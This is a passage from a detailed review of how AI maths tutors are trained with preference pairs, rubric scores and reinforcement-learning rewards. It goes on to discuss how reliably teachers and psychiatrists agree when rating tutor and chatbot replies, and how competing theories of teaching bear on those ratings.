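DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so a teacher could read everything the tutor learns from. This rarely happens in educational projects. *PERSA*, for example, counted the professor's text as the better one in every pair.

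### Generating pairs from written criteria

The pairs can also come from written criteria. Petukhova and colleagues built theirs by matching good replies from GPT-5 with versions that GPT-4.1 had made worse. In one example, which resembles the bracket mistake, a petrol tank is 7/8 full, and after someone uses 12 gallons it is half full. The simulated student correctly writes (7/8)x − 12 = (1/2)x but clears the fractions incorrectly to get 7x − 96 = 4x + 96, and concludes that the tank holds 64 gallons instead of 32.

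GPT-5's good reply asks what the equation is after adding 12 to both sides, and which side gets the 96. One of GPT-4.1's spoiled versions gives the answer, 32. Another calls the work a clever approach and doesn't mention the mistake, and a third gives a general reminder about combining like terms. Most teachers would probably agree that these are worse. But the version made less clear asks only what comes after adding 12 and what happens when you multiply by 8. Some teachers might prefer it, because the student has to find the misplaced 96 without being pointed to it. The training counts it as the worse reply, even if at half weight.

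The researchers put their view of teaching into the prompt by illustrating their criteria with better and worse replies. They also set β to 0.3. After that, people read only a sample of the pairs.

Training on these pairs taught the tutor a teaching style more reliably than accuracy. The best early version often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, even though its prompt included the correct solution. The team then made another 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers. Training on them raised the share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct from 60.1% to 70.1%.

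Ten professors and postgraduate students in language technology, rather than schoolteachers, then compared replies from different models. They preferred the imitation-trained model to the untrained one in 67.6% of comparisons. They preferred the DPO model to the imitation-trained model in only 35.3%, but this doesn't mean the imitation-trained model won, because they could also call a pair equal. Most of the clear improvement seems to have come from imitation training, which included GPT-5's good replies.

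Raters preferred the DPO model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons, and their usual complaint about GPT-5 was that it revealed the answer. They had been told that a strong reply avoids this, in nearly the same words as the prompt used to generate the training pairs. GPT-5 had also written the good replies in those pairs when told to withhold the answer, so the raters' preference may reflect GPT-5's instructions in the comparison more than its ability.

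Some projects choose the better reply without using teaching criteria. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) describes tutors for ten African languages, built with about 31,000 preference pairs in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred answers and much smaller models wrote the rejected ones. Imitation followed by DPO improved scores by 1.8% to 15.5%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Native speakers verified the dictionary entries that the questions came from and checked 100 generated samples in each language.

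This is a sensible way to teach a model correct Tigrinya or Yoruba, since small models make many mistakes in languages with little online text. But it probably teaches the model little about when to give a hint rather than explain, because the pairs weren't chosen to differ in that way.

### Scoring with a rubric

A developer can also use a rubric score directly as the reward. Someone has to choose the criteria, decide how much each counts, and score the replies. In recent work on tutoring, researchers usually choose the criteria and a language model does the scoring.

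The model that scores a reply can also weight the rubric's items. Scarlatos and colleagues wrote a rubric with six yes-or-no items: whether a reply is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, withholds the final answer, and encourages the student. GPT-4o answered all six and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. They found that the overall score worked slightly better than the average of the six items, possibly because GPT-4o could decide which items mattered in a given conversation. In effect, GPT-4o set new weights for each reply without recording them.

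The choice of scorer can greatly change the result. Petukhova and colleagues used two models to judge whether GPT-5's replies gave the student a clear next step. GPT-5 marked 76% of its own replies as doing so, while a small model trained for this kind of evaluation marked only 20%. When the researchers inspected the replies, they found that GPT-5 had often given the full solution, which left the student with nothing to do.

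Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, used a more elaborate rubric to train a Socratic maths tutor. A reward model scores a whole conversation with a simulated pupil on eight goals:

- the mathematics is correct
- the tutor doesn't reveal the answer too early
- the conversation covers the necessary steps and reaches a conclusion
- the pupil gets a manageable amount of information
- the tutor guides with questions
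- the pupil reflects on their own reasoning
- the tutor adapts when the pupil is stuck
- the tone is supportive

A conversation that ends before the teaching is complete gets no credit for any of them. PEARL's definition of revealing the answer is more flexible than the rule behind Petukhova and colleagues' pairs. A direct explanation can be acceptable if the pupil has made enough attempts, is still stuck or asks for one. If the pupil with the bracket mistake had tried three times, PEARL's tutor could show her the working without losing marks.

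### Why averaging the goals fails

For each problem, PEARL's tutor holds eight conversations with the same simulated pupil. Training makes the tutor's replies in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Averaging each conversation's scores on all the goals is the simplest way to rank the conversations, but it gives the most influence to the goals whose scores vary most.

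For example, four tutoring conversations might be scored on two goals, withholding the answer and being supportive, with one conversation for each combination of high and low scores. Withholding the answer scores 0.9 and revealing it scores 0.1, while support scores either 0.7 or 0.9. A conversation that withholds the answer but is less supportive averages 0.8, and one that reveals the answer but is more supportive averages 0.5. The tutor therefore learns mainly to withhold the answer, although nobody decided that this was more important than support.

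Chang and colleagues instead standardise the scores for each goal before averaging. From each score, they subtract the group's mean for that goal, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the example, a good score becomes +1 and a bad score −1 on both goals. The two mixed conversations now tie at 0, and only the conversation that is good on both goals scores higher.

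Standardising magnifies trivial differences. If eight conversations had almost identical scores for support, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would make the differences look large. The team therefore rounds each goal's score to one of five levels before standardising, so conversations that differ only slightly usually get the same score.

The step-by-step tests fit this account. Reinforcement learning without the new method raised the score for reflection from 57.9 to 90.8 but lowered the score for withholding the answer from 75.9 to 74.1. Standardising each goal raised the score for withholding the answer to 84.7 without lowering the score for reflection. Rounding then raised the average over all eight goals from 91.0 to 92.1. The reward model used in training also produced these scores, so they show that the tutor got better at earning its reward, but not necessarily at teaching.

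Equal weights are still a judgement about teaching, because they make a typical difference in tone count as much as a typical difference in revealing the answer. A teacher might object to that. Conversation length involves a similar choice. Without a limit, training stretched conversations to about 15 rounds. A penalty for extra turns brought this down to 6.9 and slightly raised the overall score, but the score for guiding with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6. The researchers considered this a worthwhile trade-off.

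Teachers supplied none of PEARL's training signal. Before reinforcement learning, PEARL learned to imitate conversations in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the tutor's side. The reward model learned from 803,000 examples that Gemini 3 Pro had scored. PEARL's reinforcement learning has no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Two experienced teachers checked the results by comparing 300 pairs of conversations, settling their differences by discussion. PEARL's reward model matched their verdict on 82.0% of the pairs. The figure was 94.3% where another model had given the two conversations very different scores, but 69.3% where the scores were close. The reward model from Song and colleagues' project on helpful, personalised and creative tutoring matched the teachers' verdicts on only 46.0% of the pairs. That project had defined good tutoring differently, so a reward model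 that fits one group's idea of good teaching may be of little use to another.

In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL to the model it was built on 66.5% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, which had a preference rate of 42.9% in that comparison. GPT-5.1 had no special training for tutoring, only a Socratic instruction.

### Rewarding a correct next answer

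A rubric rewards what the tutor does. A developer can instead reward what the pupil does next, which seems closer to the purpose of teaching. Scarlatos and colleagues combined the two in one score for each reply:

score = λ × (predicted chance that the student answers correctly next) + (1 − λ) × (rubric score, rescaled to between 0 and 1)

They set λ to 0.5. For each point in a MathDial conversation, they collected up to four replies, one from the human tutor and the rest from models of different quality. They paired replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which gave 9,662 training pairs, and used these to train the small Llama model with DPO.

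Suppose the tutor could reply to the bracket mistake with either "What does the 2 multiply?" or "What is 2 times 3?" The broader question might get a rubric score of 0.9 but only a 0.5 chance of a correct answer, for an average of 0.70. The narrower one might get 0.8 from the rubric and a 0.9 chance of a correct answer, for an average of 0.85. The tutor would learn to ask the narrower question, although the pupil could answer "6" without noticing her mistake.

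The trained model's replies gave students an average predicted chance of 0.65 of answering correctly on their next turn, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric score was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The trained model raised the predicted chance mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. In one conversation about the profit on strawberries, the human tutor told the student to try again, and the predicted chance was 0.33. The trained model asked the student to divide $50 by 2, and the predicted chance was 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps can be good scaffolding, meaning temporary help with something the learner can't yet do alone. But it can also leave the learner with only the arithmetic, and a reward based on the next answer doesn't distinguish between the two.

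When the researchers raised λ, predicted success generally rose and the rubric score fell. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1, which removes the rubric, did not increase predicted success further. The rubric therefore prevents some of the oversimplification, and how much depends on the value of λ that the researchers chose.

No real pupil contributed to the reward, because GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial. The "chance of success" is therefore one language model's prediction of how another would answer. Two volunteer university students compared the tutors in 50 situations and on average preferred the trained model, but they hardly agreed with each other (their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15).

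### Rewarding a solved problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, waited until the end of the conversation before giving a reward. A tutor with 7 billion parameters talks to a simulated pupil, another language model, for up to 16 turns. The pupil then attempts the problem eight times. A third model judges the conversation using two prompts, one about revealing the answer and one about the tutor's style, and runs each prompt twice. The reward is

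reward = share of attempts that are correct − λ if any of the judgements is a rejection

In this formula λ is the size of the penalty, whereas for Scarlatos and colleagues it is the weight on the student's success. Suppose that giving the full solution to the bracket problem lets the pupil get all eight attempts right but the judge rejects the conversation, while asking guiding questions leads to five correct attempts and no rejection. With λ at 0, the solution earns a reward of 1 and the questions earn 0.625, so the tutor learns to give solutions. With λ at 0.75, the solution earns 0.25 and the questions still earn 0.625, so the tutor learns to ask questions.

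The team trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the pupil's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
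| Judgements only, no reward for success | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

A tutor rewarded only for success almost always gave the answer away. Raising the penalty for doing so, λ, from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of revealed solutions by 64 points and the pupil's gain by only about 5. Larger penalties had less consistent effects. The tutor with λ at 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ at 1, so differences of a few points may be chance variation between training runs.

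LearnLM rarely revealed a solution, but the simulated pupil hardly improved either. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may give direct help too rarely, and an educator in Google's evaluation made the same complaint. But the simulated pupil has access to the whole conversation when it retries the problem, so it can score well by copying. The researchers acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a later test on a new problem. The tutors could rank quite differently on such a test.

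The researchers used no human annotations beyond the problems and their answers. A training run costs about $400 and, by their description, covers about 2,000 problems with eight conversations each. Having an experienced teacher read all 16,000 conversations would cost $128,000 at the $8 per conversation worked out earlier.

Human views of teaching enter through λ and the judge's two prompts, which contain strong views. The pupil should do most of the talking, and the tutor's messages should be short. The judge must also reject any conversation in which the tutor switches languages, even briefly. The prompt's example is a tutor who tells a student in Spanish to divide both sides by two. The rule may exist because models sometimes mix languages by accident. But a teacher of children who speak Spanish at home might switch languages on purpose, and a tutor trained under this rule would learn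 not to.

The judge's prompts also contain no instruction to check the mathematics. Correctness affects the reward only through the pupil's success rate, which a large penalty can outweigh. With λ at 1.5, a conversation that the judge rejects earns at most −0.5 even if the pupil reaches the correct solution, while one in an approved style earns 0 even if it leads the pupil to a wrong answer.

The paper's example of good tutoring, from the model with λ at 0.75, contains a mistake of this kind. A student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9. The student must have entered 81, so the square key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor asks short, encouraging questions, leads the student to the answer 81, and congratulates the student for working it out alone. In the paper's example of bad tutoring on the same problem, a general-purpose model gives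 away the whole solution but gets the correct answer, 6,561.

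## Do teachers agree on what good tutoring looks like?

Raters who have trained together on a rubric usually agree on whether a tutor noticed a pupil's mistake. They agree somewhat less on whether the tutor's help was good, and larger or less prepared groups can agree very little. How much this disagreement matters for training a language model depends on why the raters disagree.

### How researchers measure agreement

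Suppose two teachers read ten hints and label each one as either scaffolding or giving the answer away. Both choose scaffolding for five hints and giving the answer away for three. They split on the other two, once in each direction. They agree on 80% of the hints, but some of that could be luck. Each teacher called six hints scaffolding. If they had labelled at random at that rate, both would choose scaffolding 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and giving the answer away 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

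κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a widely used guide, the statisticians Landis and Koch call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales and missing ratings.

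Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. Suppose both teachers call eight hints scaffolding and split on the other two, again once in each direction. They still agree on 80%, but each has now used "scaffolding" nine times out of ten, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) reports that teachers rating machine-written questions often agreed even though kappa was low. The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. From the earlier example to this one, AC1 rises from 0.62 to 0.76 while kappa falls from 0.58 to −0.11.

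For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In one common form, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters is the variance from some raters being harsher than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. If V_items, V_raters and V_error are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ICC for one rater is 0.6. Averaging two raters' scores halves V_raters and V_error, which raises the ICC to 0.75. The ICC also depends on the items. If all the replies are about equally good, V_items is small and the ICC is low, even if the raters' scores are close together.

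### Ratings of AI tutors

In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that acts as a virtual teaching assistant, answering questions on university course forums. Using a scale of 0 to 2, two graduate students in education scored 600 answers on up to five goals, such as clearing up confusion and helping students build knowledge together. They first practised on 20 answers and discussed their differences, and the team clarified the rubric. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.81 after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. If the final figure is the reliability of the two raters' average scores, the reliability of one rater's scores is about 0.64.

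The two raters were one point apart on 11.2% of items and two points apart on 1.8%. For the two-point gaps, a researcher discussed the item with both raters and the majority decided. The team considered the one-point gaps likely to be random and divided them among the same three people to review again. They may be random, but one point is half the scale, and a consistent difference in the raters' standards could also produce these gaps.

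*SafeTutors* compared agreement across subjects and formats. Most of its figures concern the test items, which are student messages meant to tempt a tutor into a particular kind of bad teaching, rather than the tutor's replies. Undergraduates judged whether each item was scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether it really invited the kind of bad teaching it was meant to, and crowdworkers with science or technology degrees did the same. Their agreement, as Fleiss' kappa, was:

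| Raters | Format | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Single message | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Undergraduates | Conversation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Doctoral students | Single message | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Doctoral students | Conversation | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Crowdworkers | Single message | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Crowdworkers | Conversation | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

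Agreement was 0.03 to 0.06 lower for conversations, perhaps because raters also had to decide when in the conversation the problem appeared. It was highest in maths, which *SafeTutors* attributes to the more constrained problems. These differences are small, and each subject had only one doctoral student, with a second reader for 30% of the items. In a separate check, two doctoral students labelled models' actual replies as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.76.

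Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, built MRBench, a collection of 1,596 replies to pupils' maths mistakes from seven language models and from human tutors. Its rubric has eight criteria:

- recognising that there is a mistake
- pointing to where it is
- not revealing the answer
- giving correct and relevant guidance
- making the next step clear
- being consistent with what the pupil said
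- having an encouraging tone
- sounding human

Most of them have the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". Four raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 in a pilot with eight conversations. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two raters later labelled independently. But the raters were computer scientists, so we can't learn much from these figures about whether teachers agree. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they thought raters needed only to understand middle-school maths and to judge the replies as a potential user would.

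Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, describe a competition to predict such labels automatically. All six organisers labelled the same 83 replies, reached a kappa of 0.64, and discussed their disagreements before labelling the rest. Neither MRBench nor the competition gives human agreement for each criterion, but the competition's results offer an indirect clue:

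| Criterion | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Accuracy of the best program | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 73.6% | 88.0% | 54% |
| Points to where it is | 58.1% | 76.8% | 45% |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 37% |
| Makes the next step clear | 49.2% | 75.6% | 52% |

Programs did worst on guidance, which Kochmar and colleagues attribute to its being open-ended. The scores may be low because people labelled guidance inconsistently, or because it is harder for programs to judge. *EduFair-Bench* measured agreement between people directly and found a similar order. Alpha was 1.00 for recognising a mistake, 0.93 for revealing the answer, and 0.81 for both scaffolding and a clear next step. But the three researchers had refined the rubric on the same 18 conversations, so these figures are probably close to the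 best people can achieve. The order also doesn't hold in every study. The tutors in the study by Cho and colleagues agreed more about usefulness than about whether a reply sounded human.

The high figures come from small groups who had trained together or worked on the rubric. Jurenka and colleagues report much lower agreement, with alphas of 0.36 and 0.33, among about 60 educators who rated Google's first LearnLM tutor. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two science education experts to check language models' evaluations of teaching materials. One accepted 72% of the models' scores and 78% of their suggestions, and the other accepted 67% and 87%, so neither was consistently more lenient. Their kappa for the physical science materials was about 0.29, although kappa tends to be low when both raters accept most items.

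### Observers in real classrooms

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied observers of human teachers on a far larger scale. It filmed lessons by more than a thousand American teachers, and trained observers who had passed a test scored the videos with published rubrics. *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Kane and Staiger, 2012) reports that when one observer scored one lesson, lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 14% to 37% of the variance in scores, depending on the rubric. The rest came from differences between a teacher's lessons, differences between observers, and unexplained variation. To get a reliable measure of a teacher, the project had to average scores from four lessons, each scored by a different observer.

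These percentages aren't directly comparable with a kappa for tutor replies, because a teacher's lessons themselves vary. But a 2013 follow-up by Andrew Ho and Kane separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of the observer. In a Florida school district, reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.58 when the same school administrator scored a second lesson, and to 0.67 when a different administrator scored it. Observers evidently carried their own standards from one lesson to the next, so having one person judge more lessons could not replace adding a second observer.

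### Slips and vague criteria

A rater may misread a reply, click the wrong label or mark the wrong moment. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded tutoring session in which a student answers "17u" instead of "−17u". One coder records an error at the student's words, and the other records it five seconds later, when the tutor says "Not quite." The coders agree about what happened, but a kappa calculated line by line counts two disagreements. Clearer instructions about timing would remove them without changing anyone's view of teaching.

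Careful raters can also disagree because the criterion is vague. In MRBench's written definitions, the label "to some extent" covers both incomplete and completely wrong guidance, so a useful but unfinished hint can get the same label as a false one. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a different problem, that "no" could mean either missing or incorrect guidance. If people who work with the labels can read them differently, raters can too.

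Categories may also overlap. In *SafeTutors*, raters had to distinguish doing a student's thinking from discouraging the student's reflection, but a tutor who hands over a full solution may do both. That pair accounted for 23.4% of the cases where the doctoral students rejected a category or found it borderline. A rater moved another item, in which a bored student wants to talk about something else, from motivation to unproductive requests, though both categories seem reasonable.

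A precise definition can make labels consistent without making them fit what teachers mean. Jurenka and colleagues gave a language model instructions for checking whether a tutor reveals the answer, and these count even confirming that a student is right as revealing it. Another of the team's prompts gives an example of promoting active engagement in which a student correctly explains why 91 isn't prime, and the tutor replies that this is exactly right and asks about 101. That reply would fail the first check but pass the second. Raters could apply both rules perfectly, but many teachers would find it odd not to tell a pupil who has just worked something out that they are right.

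### Different views of teaching

Some disagreements remain after raters have checked their work and understood the rubric. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of AI feedback on essays by learners of English, researchers asked teachers to review the ratings on which they differed. In some cases, each teacher kept the original rating and gave a reason. This is good evidence that the ratings weren't careless errors, although the teachers might still have understood the criterion differently.

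Teachers could disagree in this way over whether to respond to the bracket mistake by showing the working or by asking a question. Education researchers have argued over a larger version of this choice for decades. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that because people can hold only a few new items in working memory at once, a beginner who has to search for a method has little capacity left for storing it in long-term memory. They therefore recommended explicit instruction, with full explanations and worked examples, and cited controlled experiments in which beginners learned more from worked examples than from solving the same problems alone. They accepted that this advantage shrinks as learners gain knowledge.

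Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that inquiry and problem-based learning are not minimally guided. In well-designed versions, teachers structure the task, prompt pupils to explain themselves, and give short explanations when pupils need them. Hmelo-Silver and her colleagues also thought Kirschner and colleagues had defined success too narrowly, since inquiry is meant to teach pupils to reason from evidence, work together and direct their own learning as well. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark answered the same year by insisting on randomised experiments that change one feature of the teaching at a time.

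A 2011 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues gave each side some support. Students learned more from explicit instruction than from discovery without help, but guided discovery worked better than other forms of teaching. In 2022, Lin Zhang, Kirschner, William Cobern and Sweller criticised science education policy for neglecting controlled studies that favoured explicit instruction. Ton de Jong and colleagues replied in 2023 that the evidence supports combining the two approaches, and Sweller and colleagues disputed their reading of the evidence the following year.

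Both sides think a beginner needs some guidance in algebra. They differ mainly over when to explain and what to count as success. A rater judging a tutor's reply has to decide both questions, and also has to guess what the pupil already knows. If she has never understood why the 2 multiplies both terms, a worked example is the better choice by Kirschner and colleagues' argument, but a question may be enough if she understands it and was careless. Her working, 2x + 3 = 14, fits both explanations, so two teachers with the same theory could still choose different replies.

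Better experiments could settle more of this, but perhaps not all. The philosopher of education Gert Biesta argued in *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2009) that calling teaching "effective" means little until we say what it is effective for. He distinguishes three purposes: qualification (gaining knowledge and skills), socialisation (joining existing communities and traditions) and subjectification (becoming someone who can think and act independently). These purposes can conflict. Suppose the worked solution teaches the pupil to expand brackets a day sooner, while the question makes her slightly better at finding her own mistakes. An experiment could measure both effects but couldn't determine which matters more.

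Some replies are indefensible even if Biesta's argument is right. Telling the pupil that x = 5.5 is correct, for example, serves none of the purposes he describes. Many disputes are also about means rather than aims, and teachers who want the same result can change their minds when they see which reply produces it. But when a rubric combines correctness, independence and encouragement into one score, whoever chose the weights has already answered Biesta's question about the purpose of education.

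### Should agreement be a pass mark?

*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) objects to the common practice of treating an agreement threshold, such as a kappa of 0.8, as evidence that labels are good enough to use. So does *Modernizing Ground Truth*, which the same three researchers wrote with two others. The main reason both papers give is that raters can agree and still be wrong. If every observer takes engagement to mean raising hands, they will agree almost perfectly but miss every pupil who is quietly absorbed in the work, and a model trained on their labels will miss those pupils too.

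In the 2026 paper, Thomas and colleagues use disagreement to locate problems. One expert might label a hint "effective scaffolding" while another, equally validly, labels it "giving away the answer". When kappa is low, researchers should examine such cases to find out whether the raters need training, the definition needs work, or both readings are legitimate. Researchers who report only that raters talked until they reached the threshold may have removed a legitimate reading from the data.

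Labels can look doubtful even after a careful process. In one conversation from the BEA competition, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly works out that each person gets 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but thinks this breaks the rule because the three numbers differ. GPT-4 confirms the numbers and explains that they don't have to match. The official label marks this reply as failing to recognise the mistake. A human tutor who says that "the answer should be 18", the total number of desserts per person, gets full credit for locating the mistake. For every reply to this student, most of the competing programs' predictions differed from the official labels. Kochmar and colleagues blame the problem's ambiguous wording, but the scoring still counted those predictions as errors.

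Thomas and colleagues recommend several other checks in the 2025 paper. One is comparative judgement, in which people compare pieces of students' work and choose the better one. In a study by Owen Henkel and Libby Hills, this raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 for short reading-comprehension answers and from 0.70 to 0.78 for reading aloud. Researchers can also test whether labels predict another result. Human graders' scores for trainee tutors' written replies to pupils had a correlation of 0.42 with the trainees' results on multiple-choice questions about the same skill. LearnLM's scores had a correlation of 0.48, so the human scores did not predict those results any better. The most demanding check is whether a system built on the labels improves learning.

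Some of these recommendations don't fully fit the argument. Part of the case for comparative judgement is that raters agree more when they use it. The 2025 paper also praises a study in which two experts raised their kappa from 0.49 to 0.85 by discussing their differences, although the 2026 paper warns that such discussions can force a consensus. Discussion could help the experts in that study find the right answer because they were checking whether statements were factually consistent, but two teachers who disagree about when to explain might only reach a compromise.

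Some agreement also matters because labels nobody can reproduce are a poor basis for training. If another teacher would have labelled the same hint differently, what the model learns depends partly on who happened to be asked. Random error also limits what labels can predict. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The lower of the single-tutor reliabilities calculated earlier from Cho and colleagues' data was 0.36, so the correlation could be at most 0.6, even if the tutors were trying to judge the right thing.

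Thomas and colleagues accept much of this. In their 2026 paper, they concede that persistently low agreement "poses clear risks" where labels have to hold across raters and settings. A reward model for a tutor that thousands of pupils will use seems to be such a case. Their defence of low-agreement labels is strongest for other uses, such as finding the few examples on which raters from different backgrounds agree and using them to train teachers.

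The ceiling of 0.6 holds only if the disagreement is random. If one teacher always asks a question first and another always shows the working after a second failed attempt, they will often disagree, but each will label consistently. A developer could test this by asking both teachers to label the same replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. If they contradict themselves, the developer needs a clearer rubric or more raters. If they repeat their labels and can defend them, more raters will only show how common each view is, and averaging their labels may produce a way of teaching that neither would use. The developer can make this comparison only by keeping each teacher's labels and reasons as well as the final score.

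## Is feedback from psychologists a different case?

The word "psychologist" covers two jobs. A learning scientist studies how people remember, practise and stay motivated, and can tell a developer when a tutor should return to a topic or how long it should let a pupil struggle. A counsellor or clinician works with people who are upset or unwell, and can judge whether a reply to a distressed pupil is kind and safe. The EduChat team doesn't say which kind its "psychology experts" were, though the chatbot's emotional-support function needed counsellors or clinicians.

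A developer can check a learning scientist's advice fairly easily. If the scientist thinks pupils will remember how to expand brackets better after practising on three separate days, the developer can give two groups different schedules and test both a month later. Learning scientists also disagree with each other, as the long argument over explicit instruction shows, but they mostly accept test results as evidence. Their feedback therefore raises much the same problems as teachers' feedback, while clinicians' feedback is harder to turn into labels.

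### Why emotional support is hard to label

The effects of emotional support appear late. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed psychiatrists who had rated chatbots' replies. One pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A rater reading the reply cannot know whether it will delay treatment.

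The rater also sees only text, whereas a clinician in a consulting room notices posture and tone of voice and may have known the patient for months. The rater has to imagine the person who will read the chatbot's reply, and another psychiatrist in the study remarked that two raters may imagine different people. Clinicians often disagree even when the patient is in front of them. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, and a meta-analysis that found clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

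Schools of therapy also differ over what a good reply does. EduChat's team drew on rational emotive behaviour therapy, in which the counsellor works on a person's beliefs. *PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses emotion-focused therapy for a Chinese counselling model. In this therapy, the counsellor helps people recognise and work through feelings they are stuck in. Other teams have built datasets on cognitive behavioural therapy or single-session therapy. If a pupil writes that failing a test proves she is worthless, a rational emotive behaviour therapist might ask what makes her believe that, while an emotion-focused therapist might spend some time on her shame.

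The choice of a school of therapy and other views about therapy enter the training data early. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini play both counsellor and client. They kept only the 1,003 conversations in which the client met at least one goal and ended with no negative emotions. This filter is convenient, but many counsellors would consider it normal for a client to leave a good first session still sad.

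### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether clinicians can agree on what a good reply is. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing delusions. For each kind, they varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

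Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. The table gives the reliability (ICC) of a single psychiatrist's scores and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
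| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

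A common guideline counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raises the figures only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Jafari and colleagues conclude that expert ratings of this kind are too unreliable to serve as ground truth for training or safety testing.

The ICCs exaggerate how much the psychiatrists usually disagreed. Each psychiatrist's score was typically about half a point from the average of the three. The models were all fairly good, so most replies got similar scores, which keeps an ICC low. Including a few very bad replies would probably have raised it. The low ICCs still matter, because a developer training a modern model has to choose between replies that are all fairly good.

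Replies about hallucinations divided the psychiatrists slightly more than those about suicide and self-harm, although the study's abstract reports that suicide and self-harm divided them most. The average distance from the mean score was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about 0.14 points. More worryingly, the six replies on which the psychiatrists differed most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

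### Three outlooks, or three people?

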